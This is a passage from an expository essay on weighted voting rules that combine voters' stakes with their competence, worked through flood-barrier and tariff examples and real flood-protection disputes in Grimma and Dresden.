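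Miller also looked for these effects in 127 multiple-choice tests taken by students. The average student answered 61.7% of the questions correctly, while the most popular answers were right 86.6% of the time. The most popular answers scored higher than the average student on every test, even though some questions had a wrong option that attracted many students. But each question had the same right answer for everyone, so this is evidence about judgment ballots.

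To study conflicting interests, Miller used surveys from the 1984 and 1988 American elections to simulate two votes on each of several issues. One was a referendum. In the other, people chose between the presidential candidates according to where they believed each stood on the issue. Many people misjudged the candidates' positions, but the results of the two votes usually differed little. The comparison takes people's opinions on the issue as given, so it measures mistakes about which candidate would act on those opinions. People who were wrong about which policy was good for them would have made the same mistake in both votes.

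### Competence about one's own aim and about the common good

Miller measures success by whether the majority's interests prevail. Berndt Rasmussen instead asks how often fallible voters choose the option better for the group as a whole, and finds that this requires two kinds of competence. One is the probability that a voter correctly judges which option serves their own aim, whether selfish or public-spirited. The other is the probability that they correctly judge which option serves the common good.

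Suppose option B has the greater total benefit, but one voter would be better off with A. If this voter is self-interested and judges their own interest correctly 75% of the time, they vote for B only 25% of the time. The better such voters are at judging their own interests, the less often they vote for the better option for the group. For everyone else, competence at voting for their own aim equals competence at voting for the better option for the group, either because B is better for them too or because they are trying to serve the group.

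A mistake about one's own interest therefore does harm only when the voter would gain from B. Someone who would lose from B but votes for it by mistake adds support for the option with the greater total benefit.

Competence about the common good would not work as a basis for weights in the private-interest model. Voters with an interest in A choose B, the better option for the group, with probability 0.25. The log-odds of 0.25 are negative, so a vote for A from one of these voters would count as a vote for B. The organizers would also need to know in advance which option was better for the group and who would lose from it. This kind of competence is still useful for predicting how well a voting rule will work. With equal stakes, a 60–40 division, and everyone right about their own interests 75% of the time, its average is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25, or 0.55, the same as the expected vote share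 in Miller's model. Since the average is above one half, a large enough electorate will almost certainly choose the better option if its members' errors are independent.

The same reasoning applies to mixed motives. If a member of the smaller group stops voting selfishly and tries to serve the common good with the same 75% accuracy, their chance of voting for the better option rises from 25% to 75%, which raises the average across all voters. The exception is someone who judges the common good much less accurately than their own interest, as the larger group does in Wolff's example, where the average is 48%.

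In small groups, an average competence slightly above one half doesn't guarantee that the majority will be right more than half the time. Berndt Rasmussen gives an example in which one of three voters is always right and the other two are right 28% of the time. The average is 0.52, but the majority is right only 48% of the time. Philip Boland proved that an average of at least ½ + 1/(2n), where n is the number of voters, is sufficient however competence is distributed. This threshold is about 0.67 for three voters and 0.5005 for 1,001.

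### Bundles of votes

For the case of unequal stakes, Berndt Rasmussen considers treating each vote as if it belonged to a separate voter, so that someone with three votes counts as three people. The earlier results would apply directly if those votes were independent, but they are not, because anyone who learns how one of the three was cast also knows how the other two were.

One of Berndt Rasmussen's examples, restated in terms of bundles, shows that a group can be less likely to choose the better option when some people hold several votes. Three people hold two votes, two votes and one vote. They vote for the option that is better for the group with probabilities 0.9, 0.4 and 0.41, respectively. Competence averages 0.602 across the five votes, but the better option wins only 59.8% of the time. It would win 70.3% of the time if five separate people held those votes, with the same accuracy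 for each vote and independent errors.

Bundles matter less if different people's mistakes offset each other. Suppose the person with one vote always votes against the second person, and so is right 60% of the time. Together they always cast at least one vote for the better option, so it wins whenever the first person supports it, which is 90% of the time. Few groups can rely on their members' mistakes offsetting each other this completely.

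Berndt Rasmussen adapts a theorem by Krishna Ladha to show when large numbers of votes still help. The result depends on the chance that two votes picked at random are both right. This chance is the square of the votes' accuracy if they are independent and equally accurate. It is higher for two votes in the same bundle, because they are always right or wrong together. If competence, averaged over all the votes, is above one half, the probability of a correct decision approaches 1 as the number of votes grows and the average chance that both votes in a pair are right falls toward the square of the average competence. Giving everyone a hundred times as many votes doesn't help, because the bundles grow in the same proportion.

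Suppose one person has a fifth of all the votes, thousands of others share the rest equally, and everyone independently has a 0.6 chance of supporting the better option. The others will split almost exactly 60 to 40, which gives the better option a lead of 16% of all the votes. The large holder's 20% outweighs that lead and decides the outcome, so the group is right about 60% of the time. Adding more people doesn't change this if they share the same four-fifths of the votes.

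Shared evidence also makes different people's votes depend on one another. Berndt Rasmussen concedes that the available theorems cover either bundles or shared evidence but not both, and calls cases with both the most interesting. These cases are also the most realistic, because people with very different stakes in a local decision often read the same newspaper.

### Well-informed voters on the losing side

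People with more at stake have more reason to learn about a decision. Berndt Rasmussen notes that being better informed helps if their interests coincide with the common good, since they then support the better option more reliably, but can be quite harmful if their interests conflict with it. Downs's argument gives some reason to doubt that high stakes lead people to inform themselves, because becoming informed takes time and effort and one voter is unlikely to change the result. This doubt is weaker when votes are proportional to stakes, because people with high stakes then also have a better chance of changing the result.

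Suppose a tariff would benefit each of four producers by 10 units and cost each of 600 customers 0.1 units. The total gain is 40 units and the total loss is 60, so the group should reject it. Each producer judges their own interests correctly 90% of the time, and each customer 60% of the time. If votes are weighted by stake, with one vote per unit, the expected count is 60 votes for the tariff and 40 against. It passes about 95% of the time, although it would almost certainly fail if each person had one vote. The average voter opposes the tariff about 60% of the time, but the producers hold 40 of the 100 weighted votes and usually support it.

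The weights s(2p − 1) make matters worse. They give each producer 8 votes and each customer 0.02, so the four producers have 32 votes in total and the 600 customers have 12. These weights are best when people's interests are independent. Here all the customers have the same interest, but the formula treats each customer's ballot as evidence about that customer alone.

If the organizers know that the 600 customers share an interest but not which option serves it, each customer's ballot is evidence about what would benefit them all, and the ballots should be combined using log-odds. A 360 to 240 vote against the tariff then leaves almost no doubt that it would hurt the customers, so their whole stake of 60 should count against it. If the four producers all vote in favor, their stake of 40 should count for it, and the tariff fails. When interests are shared within groups but conflict between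 them, ballots should be weighted by competence to identify each group's interest, and the groups' interests should then be weighted by stake to make the final decision.

Voters could do much of this themselves. Goodin and Spiekermann (2014) propose that people with the same interests pool their information about what is good for them and vote accordingly, which they call epistemic solidarity. They find that the more numerous "Masses" will then almost always defeat better-informed and more cohesive "Elites", even if the Elites do the same. In the tariff case, the customers could poll themselves and all vote for whichever side most of them thought was right, which would usually defeat the tariff by 60 votes to 40. Members of the larger group need only be slightly better than chance at judging their interests, but they must have some idea of who shares those interests. A customer who also owns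 shares in a producer, for example, might join the wrong poll.

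## Experts with little at stake against residents with much

The organizers of the tariff vote knew that the 600 customers shared an interest, but in many decisions nobody knows whether the voters do. Suppose a town lets five people choose between two flood barrier designs, A and B. Two are engineers who work in the town but live elsewhere. Each has a stake of 1 and a 90% chance of voting for the design that is better for them. The other three are residents with homes near the river. Each has a stake of 10 and a 60% chance of voting for the design that is better for them. For each of the five, the two designs are equally likely beforehand to be the better one, and the voters' errors are independent.

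One design may be less likely to fail in a flood, in which case all five people have the same interest. Or one may protect the upstream streets better and the other the downstream streets, so each person's interest depends on where they live or work. In both cases, voters mark the design they think is better for them, and the completed ballots look the same.

### When one design is better for everyone

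These are the competences of Shapley and Grofman's panel of five, so the log-odds rule is again right 92.7% of the time. The engineers decide if they agree with each other, and otherwise the residents' majority decides.

Under stake-proportional weights, each resident has ten votes and each engineer has one. Any two residents together have 20 votes, and the other three people have at most 12. The residents' majority therefore always decides, and the group is right only 64.8% of the time. Simple majority is right 87.7% of the time, which is much closer to the log-odds rule.

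To compare these results with the case of independent interests, we need to convert them to units of benefit. All 32 units of stake depend on the same choice, so if the group is right with probability P, the chosen design is better than the other by 32(2P − 1) units on average. This is 27.3 units under log-odds weights, 24.1 under simple majority and 9.5 under stake-proportional weights.

### When each person has their own interest

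If interests are independent, a ballot indicates an expected gain of s(2p − 1) for the person who cast it, which is 0.8 units for an engineer and 2 for a resident. It provides no information about anyone else.

Under stake-proportional weights, the residents' majority still decides. The majority's average margin is 1.5 ballots, as it was for the country of three people, and each ballot is worth 2 units. The engineers are as likely to be on the losing side as on the winning side, so they add nothing on average. The expected net benefit, meaning the total gain from the chosen design compared with the other, is

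1.5 × 2 = 3.0

Under log-odds weights, the engineers decide whenever they agree, which now happens only half the time. They then gain 1.6 units between them, and the residents gain nothing on average, because the engineers' ballots are unrelated to what the residents need. When the engineers disagree, the residents' majority decides and the expected gain is 3.0. The overall figure is

0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 3.0 = 2.3

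Simple majority gives 2.85. Its shortfall of 5% is what Azrieli calls the price of "one person, one vote".

| Rule | Chance of being right, shared interests | Net benefit, shared interests | Net benefit, independent interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds weights | 0.927 | 27.3 | 2.30 |
| Simple majority | 0.877 | 24.1 | 2.85 |
| Stake-proportional weights | 0.648 | 9.5 | 3.00 |

The benefits are much larger when interests are shared, because nobody loses from a correct choice. When interests are independent, one person's gain is often another's loss, and most of the residents' ballots are weak evidence even of what would benefit the voter.

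### When nobody knows which case applies

Let λ be the probability that the five share an interest. With probability 1 − λ their interests are independent, and everyone's accuracy is the same in both cases. The expected net benefit of each rule is then an average of the two figures in the table:

- Stake-proportional weights: 3.00(1 − λ) + 9.47λ
- Simple majority: 2.85(1 − λ) + 24.13λ
- Log-odds weights: 2.30(1 − λ) + 27.30λ

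Stake-proportional weights do better than simple majority by 0.15 if interests are independent and worse by about 14.7 if they are shared, so the two rules do equally well when λ is about 1%. Simple majority does better than log-odds weights by 0.55 if interests are independent and worse by about 3.2 if they are shared, so those two rules do equally well when λ is about 15%. The residents' majority should therefore decide if λ is below about 1%, simple majority is best between about 1% and 15%, and the log-odds rule is best above that.

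The individual votes show why the thresholds are so low. The three rules give different results only when the engineers agree with each other and most of the residents oppose them. Suppose one resident sides with the engineers and two don't. If interests are independent, the ballots indicate a gain of 3.6 units from the engineers' choice and a loss of 4, so the group loses only 0.4 units by overruling the two residents. If interests are shared, the engineers' choice is 54 times as likely to be right as wrong, and 32 units are at stake, so even a small chance that interests are shared justifies following the engineers.

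If all three residents oppose the engineers, following the engineers loses 4.4 units when interests are independent. When interests are shared, the engineers' choice is 24 times as likely to be right as wrong. The possible loss is now large enough that λ must reach 15% before the engineers should win.

No other rule could do better in any of the three ranges. If the engineers disagree with each other, or if they agree with most of the residents, the same design is better whether or not interests are shared. With these numbers, weighting each person's vote by their stake times their log-odds would always produce the same winner as simple majority.

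A group with no idea of λ might reasonably choose simple majority here, because that rule loses 5% of the achievable benefit if interests are independent and 12% if they are shared. Log-odds weights lose 23% if interests are independent, and stake-proportional weights lose 65% if interests are shared.

### How far the thresholds depend on the numbers

No published study gives these thresholds. They follow from an invented example, and other plausible numbers move them a long way.

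| Change to the example | Simple majority becomes best at | Log-odds rule becomes best at |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 15% |
| Each resident has a stake of 100 | 5% | 20% |
| Each engineer is right 70% of the time | 6% | 46% |
| Residents are right 90% of the time if interests are independent | 14% | 47% |

Raising the residents' stakes has little effect on the thresholds, which never go above about 5% and 20% however large the stakes become. This is because a resident with more to lose from having their own interest overruled also has more to lose if the barrier fails.

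The residents' accuracy about their own interests matters much more. The example assumes that residents are no better at judging which design protects their street than which design is less likely to fail. Most people would probably find the question about their own street easier. If residents answer it correctly 90% of the time, the log-odds rule is best only when a shared interest is nearly as likely as not.

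The example assumes a large, known gap in competence and a group small enough for two people to change the outcome, so it doesn't show that experts usually deserve more votes. Even where everyone shares a goal, giving competent people extra votes may rarely change the result. *One Person, One Weight* simulated the distribution of skills in large groups and found that the weights that maximize accuracy almost always select the same option as a simple majority.

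Uncertainty about λ matters mainly when the better judges and the people with more at stake are different people. If all five people had the same competence and the same stake, both rules would reduce to simple majority, which would be best for every λ. Schmitz and Tröger prove a related result for people who know their own interests but whose interests may be correlated, as when a military threat would make everyone more inclined to support defense spending. If one person's larger gain from an option is never a sign that others are less likely to gain a lot from it, simple majority is best among rules that treat people alike and never reward dishonesty.

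An all-or-nothing λ is also a simplification, because most interests are partly shared. *Collective decisions with interdependent valuations* models a group in which each person's information is mainly about the policy best for them, but also affects what is best for everyone else. It compares choosing the average of the proposed policies with choosing the median, for different degrees of interdependence, and suggests applying the model to voting rights in the council of the European Central Bank.

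Members of the International Monetary Fund, which lends to countries in financial crisis, also have both common and conflicting interests, as Takagi (2018) explains in *Weighted Voting and Information Acquisition in Committees*. Some critics are concerned with whose interests count, and say that the voting system gives the United States too much power and developing countries too little. Others are concerned with whether decisions are correct, and say that the Fund gave bad advice after the Asian crisis of 1997. Each country has a fixed number of basic votes plus votes that depend on its financial contribution. Contributions are a poor measure of competence, and they don't reflect how much a rescue program matters to the country that needs it.

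### Why fixed weights may not be enough

In the barrier example, a weighted majority rule was best for every λ. That isn't true in general. With any number of people, n, the group maximizes expected total benefit by choosing A when

λ · S · [P(ballots | A) − P(ballots | B)] / 2 + (1 − λ) · Σ xᵢsᵢ(2pᵢ − 1) / 2ⁿ > 0

S is again the total stake, and the probabilities in brackets assume that interests are shared. The last part is divided by 2ⁿ because all 2ⁿ possible sets of ballots are equally likely when interests are independent.

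When λ is 1, only the first part remains, and it is positive exactly when the log-odds count favors A. When λ is 0, only the second part remains, and it is the weighted count for fallible voters with private interests. When λ is between 0 and 1, the rule adds the two parts. The second part is a sum with one term per person, but the first depends on products of everyone's probabilities. The effect of one person's vote on the total can therefore depend on how the others voted, which fixed weights don't allow.

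Suppose there are four engineers and four residents, with the same stakes and accuracies as before, and λ is 10%. If all four engineers vote for A and all four residents vote for B, A is better by 4.6 units on average, so the engineers should win. If three engineers and one resident vote for A and the others vote for B, then B is better by 0.7 units on average, so the residents should win.

No fixed weights can produce both results. If everyone in a group has the same number of votes, an engineer needs more votes than a resident for A to win the first case, and fewer for B to win the second. Varying the weights within a group doesn't help, because the residents have to win the second case no matter which engineer and which resident dissent, and averaging over all 16 combinations gives the same contradiction.

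The best decision changes because the ballots are also evidence about whether interests are shared. Four engineers who are each right 90% of the time would be unanimous 66% of the time if they were all judging the same thing, but only 12.5% of the time if their interests were independent. In the example, unanimity in both groups raises the probability of a shared interest from 10% to 19%. The three-to-one splits lower it to 4%, so the residents' larger stakes determine the best decision.

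Schmitz and Tröger describe a case with three people whose interests are correlated, in which the best simple rule does worse than one that chooses whichever option an odd number of people prefer. A unanimous group gets its way under this rule, but if the group splits two to one, the one person does. They call such a rule "rather fragile" because people have reason to vote honestly under it only if they have the right beliefs about one another.

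### Who is in a position to know

A town might try to estimate λ from past votes. The engineers would agree 82% of the time if interests were always shared and 50% of the time if they were always independent. They would agree in 50.3% of votes if λ were 1% and in 54.8% if it were 15%. The town would need about 500 comparable votes to tell these two rates apart with reasonable confidence, and few towns would have that many.

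The residents may know more about λ than the organizers do. They know which streets they live on, and they can ask the engineers whether the designs differ in reliability or in whom they protect. Suppose the engineers announce their opinions before the vote and the residents then vote under stake-proportional weights. If the residents know that the designs differ in reliability, they can all follow the engineers when the engineers agree and vote on their own opinions when the engineers disagree. The group is then right 92.7% of the time, the same as under log-odds weights. If the residents know that the designs protect different streets, they can ignore the engineers' choice and achieve the full 3.0 units.

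This supports Brighouse and Fleurbaey's view well that experts should influence decisions through persuasion instead of extra votes. The residents benefit from the engineers' competence when it is relevant and keep control when it isn't. But they have to recognize whether the engineers share their interests. If they follow the engineers when interests are independent, the expected benefit falls to 2.3, and if they ignore the engineers when interests are shared, it falls from 27.3 to 9.5.

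They also have to know whom to trust. Berndt Rasmussen gives an example of three people with an average competence of 0.7 who all vote the same way as a renowned authority among them. The authority's competence is only 0.6, so the group is right 60% of the time, less often than its average member would be. If the town had a track record to base weights on, those weights would avoid that mistake.

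The number of votes people have may also affect how hard they try to be right. Takagi considers people with a shared goal and equal ability who have to pay for better information. If information is free, equal votes produce the most accurate decisions. If it is expensive, unequal votes can do better, because people with more votes have more reason to pay for it. In the barrier example, stake-proportional votes would give the residents a reason to study the designs, while log-odds weights would give them little say in the decision. But each resident's accuracy would have to rise from 0.6 to about 0.83 for the residents' majority to be right as often as the original log-odds rule.

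### Engineers who know the facts but not what residents value

In the example so far, the engineers are right 90% of the time about the whole question. Real engineers may be right that often about how a barrier will perform but know much less about what people want from it. Brighouse and Fleurbaey make this distinction when they reject extra votes for experts.

Suppose that whichever design holds back more water also does more to cut the town off from the river. The better design for the town then depends on which one that is, a question of fact, and on whether protection or access to the river matters more to people there, a question of value. The engineers are still right about the fact 90% of the time, but only 60% of the time about the value. Someone chooses the better design if they are right about both or wrong about both, so an engineer's competence is

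0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58

An engineer is now a slightly worse judge than a resident. The two engineers may also have learned the same assumptions about what towns want, which would make them right or wrong about the value together. In that case, they agree on the right answer in 49% of all votes and on the wrong answer in 33%. When they agree, the log-odds that they are right are 0.40, slightly less than for a single resident.

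The best rule is therefore to let the residents' majority decide, which gives the right answer 64.8% of the time. If the town weighted the engineers by their 90% record on technical questions, it would be right only 60.7% of the time. That weighting uses the wrong p, because p in the log-odds formula is the probability of being right about the question on the ballot.

The town can do far better by asking two questions. Suppose each resident is right 90% of the time about whether protection or access matters more, and 62.5% of the time about which design holds back more water. Those figures produce the competence of 0.6 that the residents have had all along. If one engineer answers the factual question and the residents vote on the other, the residents' majority is right about the value 97.2% of the time. The town then chooses the better design with probability

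0.9 × 0.972 + 0.1 × 0.028 = 0.878

No weighting of the five original ballots comes close to this, because a single vote for A or B doesn't show whether it came from a good judgment of the facts or a poor judgment of the values.

### Flood walls in Grimma and Dresden

One such dispute took place in Grimma, a town of about 18,000 people in Saxony, Germany. In 2002 the river Mulde flooded its historic center up to 3.5 meters deep. Hydraulic engineers then proposed a concrete wall about 3 meters high and 1,200 meters long. Will reports in *Integrating Technical Flood Protection and Heritage Conservation Planning for Grimma, Saxony* that the city council and the permit authority promptly rejected the plan, although nobody questioned that the wall would work. Residents did not want to lose contact with the river, according to Dutch Water Sector's *German and Dutch river flood protection benefits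 from more mum, less dad*.

Extra votes for the engineers would have been hard to justify here, because their opponents accepted the point on which the engineers were experts. The town needed a different set of options. Will, an architect, belonged to a university team that helped fit the barrier into the town. *Hochwasserschutz für Grimma* (2019), a brochure from Saxony's dam authority, the Landestalsperrenverwaltung des Freistaates Sachsen, describes the result. Builders put a new wall in front of the medieval one, faced it with local stone and copied the old windows and arches. Floodgates keep the river accessible in normal weather.

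The engineers' knowledge still limited the residents' options. Will explains that a flood in Grimma can be forecast only 10 to 12 hours ahead, which ruled out relying on temporary barriers, and that upstream measures would not have reduced the danger enough for the town to do without walls.

The redesign may also have led to costly flood damage. Dutch Water Sector says it delayed the barrier by a few years, and Grimma flooded again in June 2013, before the barrier was finished. The dam authority puts the 2002 damage at €220 million and describes the 2013 damage as similar. The whole barrier cost about €57 million. In DW's *Under water in Grimma*, the mayor says a working protection system would have kept the 2013 flood out.

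This doesn't mean the town should have accepted the first plan. Construction lasted from 2007 to 2019, partly because the ground under the old town is so permeable that the barrier needed an underground wall averaging 12 meters deep. The engineers' original wall would presumably have needed one too, and might also have been unfinished in 2013. But residents and engineers shared an interest in avoiding the harm from delay, and a vote on the look of the wall would not have measured that harm.

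The argument continues in Laubegast, a district of Dresden on the Elbe. Landeshauptstadt Dresden's *Hochwasserschutz Dresden-Laubegast (Stromelbe)* (2026), a presentation to residents in January, rules out an entirely fixed wall along the district's main riverfront. The city is studying a combination of fixed and removable parts, up to 4.5 meters high on that stretch. Landesdirektion Sachsen's *Hochwasserschutz für Dresden-Laubegast genehmigt* (2021) announced approval of a separate barrier on an old arm of the river and notes that high floods completely surround the district.

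The city has two possible lines for the main barrier. A barrier beside the river would affect views and historic buildings. One along a street farther back could be less than half as high, but would not protect the whole district. People living between that street and the river have a stake in the choice that their neighbors farther inland may not share, and that stake is a good reason to give their votes more weight.

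Everyone behind the riverside barrier, on the other hand, would have the same interest in having its removable parts up in time. The city estimates that for a hundred-year flood, at least 63 people would have to assemble them along one kilometer of riverbank within a warning period of about 60 hours. It considers this technically possible but has left open whether it could organize the work. On that question, the vote of someone who has run such an operation should count for more than the vote of someone who only has a house behind the barrier.

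## Proposals that combine stake and competence in one rule

A town that must settle every question about its flood barrier with a single ballot might want to give more votes to people who know more and to people who have more to lose. The simplest hybrid rules add a voter's stake to the log-odds that the voter is correct, or multiply the two. Three tests help show which formulas make sense.

First, a combined rule should maximize something people could reasonably want, such as the chance of a correct decision or expected total benefit. Any set of weights maximizes the weighted number of people who get their way, so the objective has to make sense independently of the weights. Second, a ballot from someone who is right with probability p = 0.5 should have zero weight, because it carries no more information than a coin toss. Third, the winner shouldn't depend on the units used to measure stakes.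 Switching from euros to cents doesn't change anyone's interests, so it shouldn't change the decision.

Log-odds weights pass all three tests. Stake-proportional weights pass the second test only if everyone knows their own interest, as Brighouse and Fleurbaey assume. Otherwise someone with a large stake could vote by tossing a coin and still keep their full weight.

### Adding stake to log-odds

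The sum rule gives each person s + ln(p/(1 − p)) votes. It fails the second test, because a resident with a stake of 10 who votes at random still has 10 votes.

It also fails the third. In the barrier example, each of the two engineers has a stake of 1 and a p of 0.9, and each of the three residents has a stake of 10 and a p of 0.6. Suppose one unit of stake is worth €1,000. The table shows what happens if the organizers measure the same stakes in larger units.

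| Unit of stake | Engineer's votes | Resident's votes | Who decides | Chance of being right, shared interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €1,000 | 3.20 | 10.41 | The residents' majority | 64.8% |
| €5,000 | 2.40 | 2.41 | The majority of all five | 87.7% |
| €10,000 | 2.30 | 1.41 | The engineers, if they agree | 92.7% |

The organizers could first divide every stake by some standard amount so that the currency no longer matters, but the choice of standard would then matter just as much. Dividing by the group's total stake means the engineers win whenever they agree, while dividing by the average stake gives the same result as simple majority.

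The sum rule maximizes the difference in total benefit plus the log-odds that one option is better for everyone. But the first term assumes that each ballot correctly reports the voter's own interest, while the second assumes that it is a fallible judgment about a shared question. No ballot can be both, and nobody has an obvious reason to maximize the sum of the two terms.

### Multiplying stake by log-odds

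The product, s × ln(p/(1 − p)), does better because it is zero when p is 0.5, and changing the units of stake multiplies everyone's votes by the same number.

In the barrier example, the product rule gives each engineer 2.20 votes and each resident 4.05, and these weights always produce the same winner as simple majority. The product rule therefore comes second whether interests are shared (87.7% accuracy) or independent (a net benefit of 2.85 units).

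That sensible-looking compromise depends on the numbers. Two engineers and one resident beat the other two residents by only 8.45 to 8.11. If each resident's stake were 11 instead of 10, any two residents who agreed would win, and the group would be right only 64.8% of the time when interests are shared. If each resident's stake were 3, the engineers would win whenever they agreed. When interests are shared, neither change in stake is a reason to trust the engineers' judgment more or less.

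The product of stake and log-odds would maximize accuracy if a stake of 10 meant that ten people, each with competence p, had independently reached the opinion on the ballot. Their agreement would multiply the odds by p/(1 − p) ten times, which is equivalent to multiplying the log-odds weight by 10. But a resident with a stake of 10 has formed only one opinion, so the rule counts the same evidence ten times.

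The product rule is also unsuitable for private interests. Suppose one person has a stake of 1 and is right about their own interest 99.9% of the time, and another has a stake of 4 and is right 80% of the time. The product gives them 6.91 and 5.55 votes, so the first person wins if they disagree. Yet following the first person's ballot gives them an expected gain of about 1 unit, while following the second person's gives that person 2.4. As someone's probability of being right approaches 1, their number of votes grows without limit, so a person the decision barely affects could become a dictator by being sure of what they want.

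An expert with no stake, however, gets no votes. If the correct answer is the same for everyone, the group would discard what may be its best evidence.

### A product that passes the tests

The weight for fallible voters with private interests, s(2p − 1), is also a product of stake and competence. It maximizes expected total benefit when interests and errors are independent, equals zero when p is 0.5, and doesn't depend on the units. Unlike the log-odds version, it never exceeds s, so a barely affected voter who is certain of their own interest still gets very little weight.

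The rule passes the tests, but it isn't right for every decision. In the barrier example, it lets a majority of the residents decide, as stake-proportional weights do, so it does badly if the five people share an interest.

### Estimating interests first, then adding them up

A better way to combine stake and competence is to use them at different stages, as the organizers of the tariff vote could. In the first step, everyone gives an opinion on the facts that determine who would gain from which option, and the group combines these opinions by log-odds. In the second, it uses the result to estimate what each person would gain or lose, and adds up the estimates. If the first step gives a probability P that some fact is true, the group should choose A when

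Σ [P · aᵢ + (1 − P) · bᵢ] > 0

where aᵢ is person i's gain from having A instead of B if the fact is true, and bᵢ is the same person's gain if it is false. Either number can be negative.

Suppose the choice of barrier depends on whether the ground under the riverbank is firm or permeable, with equal probability. If it is firm, design A is better for the two upstream residents and worse for the one downstream resident. If it is permeable, the reverse is true. Both engineers work upstream and share the upstream residents' interest. With the usual stakes, the group gains 12 units more from A than from B if the ground is firm, and 12 more from B than from A if it is permeable. Each engineer judges the ground correctly 90% of the time, and each resident 60% of the time.

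Now suppose both engineers think the ground is firm and all three residents think it is permeable. On an ordinary ballot with stake-proportional weights, the upstream residents vote for B and everyone else votes for A, so B wins by 20 to 12. The two-step rule first estimates the probability that the ground is firm. These opinions again give odds of 24 to 1 for firm ground, so P is 0.96. A is therefore better on average by 0.96 × 12 − 0.04 × 12, or about 11 units.

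The table shows the chance that each rule selects the design with the greater total benefit. The second column of figures is for the case where the engineers work downstream instead, which reduces the group's gain from the better design to 8 units but doesn't change which design is better.

| Rule | Engineers work upstream | Engineers work downstream |
|---|---|---|
| Stake-proportional weights, ordinary ballots | 55.2% | 55.2% |
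| Log-odds weights, ordinary ballots | 90.9% | 10.9% |
| Two-step rule | 92.7% | 92.7% |

Giving the engineers extra votes on an ordinary ballot works well only if they want what is best for the group. The two-step rule uses their knowledge of the ground without giving their own interests extra weight. A resident who knows nothing about the ground has no effect on P, but their stake still counts in full in the second step. Under s(2p − 1), the same resident would have no weight at all, so their stake would not count either.

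The rule passes all three tests and includes the earlier results as special cases. It reduces to log-odds weights if everyone gains from the same option, and to s(2p − 1) if each person's interest depends on a separate fact that only they know anything about. In general it isn't a weighted majority rule, because it requires more than a vote for A or B. The organizers also need to know how each person's interests depend on the facts, which they could learn by asking people which design they would want on firm ground and which on permeable ground.

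A more serious problem is that people may lie about the facts. In this example, the downstream resident is always worse off under the design that is better for the group, and so has a reason to say the opposite of what they believe about the ground. If only the resident lies, the two-step rule's accuracy falls from 92.7% to 90.9%. But if the engineers also work downstream and lie, it falls to 10.9%, no better than log-odds weights on ordinary ballots.

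*Committee decisions* finds a similar limit on preliminary votes, in which members share their information before the binding vote. If members have similar preferences and beliefs, each has reason to report honestly as long as the others do, and all then cast the same binding vote. Members with extreme preferences or initial beliefs may have reason to hide what they know. Even when no member has such a reason, the group can keep voting in a way that makes the preliminary vote uninformative.

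The order and form of the voting also matter. *Voting with interdependent values* (Gershkov, Kleiner and colleagues, 2023) studies procedures that all produce the same winner when people know their own interests. When people's interests also depend on what others know, the same procedures can produce very different winners. A town that adopted the two-step rule would therefore have to design the voting procedure as carefully as the formula.

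Experts with little at stake would at least be easier to trust. Each engineer has only 1 unit to gain from a successful lie, and may have a professional reputation to lose. The town could also check the engineers' reports against what the builders find when they dig. Such experts may not work very hard on the question, but the town can pay them for their time. It would be much harder to justify giving them votes because they were paid.

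### Brighouse and Fleurbaey on unequal competence

Brighouse and Fleurbaey also want to keep expert knowledge separate from voting power. They distinguish formal power, such as votes and vetoes, from the other ways people affect a decision. An expert who persuades voters with good reasons may legitimately have more influence than their stake would justify, because the voters have thought about those reasons and accepted them as their own. Influence from charm, manipulation, threats or bribes doesn't meet that condition. In principle, Brighouse and Fleurbaey would count this influence as part of a person's power and adjust the person's votes to offset it. They concede that nobody could measure it well enough, so they would suppress it where possible and apply proportionality only to formal power.

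Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that technical knowledge gives nobody a right to represent other people's interests. This is a good objection to log-odds weights in cases like the one where the engineers work downstream, but it doesn't apply to s(2p − 1), where p measures only how well people judge what is good for themselves. They discuss that ability separately, as part of what they call moral competence, which also includes the ability and willingness to recognize and act on others' interests. They consider a hybrid rule under which "power should be proportional to stakes and to moral competence", but reject it for most adults because any measure of moral competence would be highly controversial and people would suffer from an officially low score.

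That harm can exceed the benefit of better weights. When Abby, Beth and Charlie chose between two restaurants, giving Charlie fewer votes for being poorly informed raised the expected benefit from 0.6 units to 1.1. If being publicly rated a poor judge of their own interests hurts Charlie by more than 0.5 units, the friends would do better to keep votes proportional to stake.

Some mistakes may also be difficult to identify. Brighouse and Fleurbaey see nothing wrong with people voting on conflicting beliefs about a policy's effects if all those beliefs are reasonably well informed. They add that what is good for people depends substantially on what those people consider important. An official who gave someone a low p for preferring a river view to a dry cellar might be measuring a difference in values rather than an error.

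Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose a competence threshold instead of graded weights. People above it have their votes weighted by stake, with no adjustment for competence. Below it, the rules may treat people differently, but only on grounds that the authorities could defend in public. Age is one such ground. Most children acquire the relevant abilities at about the same time, so an age limit doesn't stigmatize anyone, and waiting a little too long for the vote harms a child less than getting some rights too early. Prisoners keep a stake in many political decisions, especially those that will affect them after their release, so Brighouse and Fleurbaey think that taking away their vote is usually unjustified. They also suspect that societies exclude too many people with milder cognitive disabilities.

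People below the threshold still have interests at stake, and Brighouse and Fleurbaey derive their principle from a more basic one, that everyone's interests should be effectively represented in proportion to their stakes. Someone who can partly represent themselves would keep votes in proportion to their competence, and a trustee would cast the rest. The trustee should be whoever is most likely to correctly account for that person's interests.

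Suppose someone has a stake of 10 and is right about their own interest 60% of the time, while a trustee is independently right about it 80% of the time. If competence means 2p − 1, the person keeps 2 votes and the trustee gets 8. Together they cast 10 votes when they agree, and a net 6 for the trustee's choice when they disagree. The person's expected gains in those two cases are 7.1 and 4.5 units, so the scheme gives the person's interests somewhat too much weight compared with those of people who know their own interests perfectly. The weight s(2p − 1) would leave the person with 2 votes and discard the other 8. The trustee adds information about what the person needs, much as the first step of the two-step rule does for a whole group.

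Brighouse and Fleurbaey want the whole electorate to share the representation of children equally, rather than giving extra votes in general elections to parents, the obvious trustees. Parents may be good judges of a child's short-term interests without being better than other people at judging the child's long-term political interests. Brighouse and Fleurbaey take the same view of future generations, and warn that assuming childless people don't care about the future would insult them and might even make them stop caring. But sharing children's votes equally among all adults changes nobody's relative weight, so the result is the same as giving children no votes, unless adults think about children when they vote.

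### Spreading votes over several questions

The stigma might disappear if people chose their own weights. Bradley and Thompson (2011), in *A (mainly epistemic) case for multiple-vote majority rule*, propose that a group with five questions to decide, for example, should give each member five votes to distribute among the questions. Members who want the group to be right will put more votes on the questions they know most about and may skip the others. Everyone has the same total number of votes, and nobody has to rate anyone else's competence.

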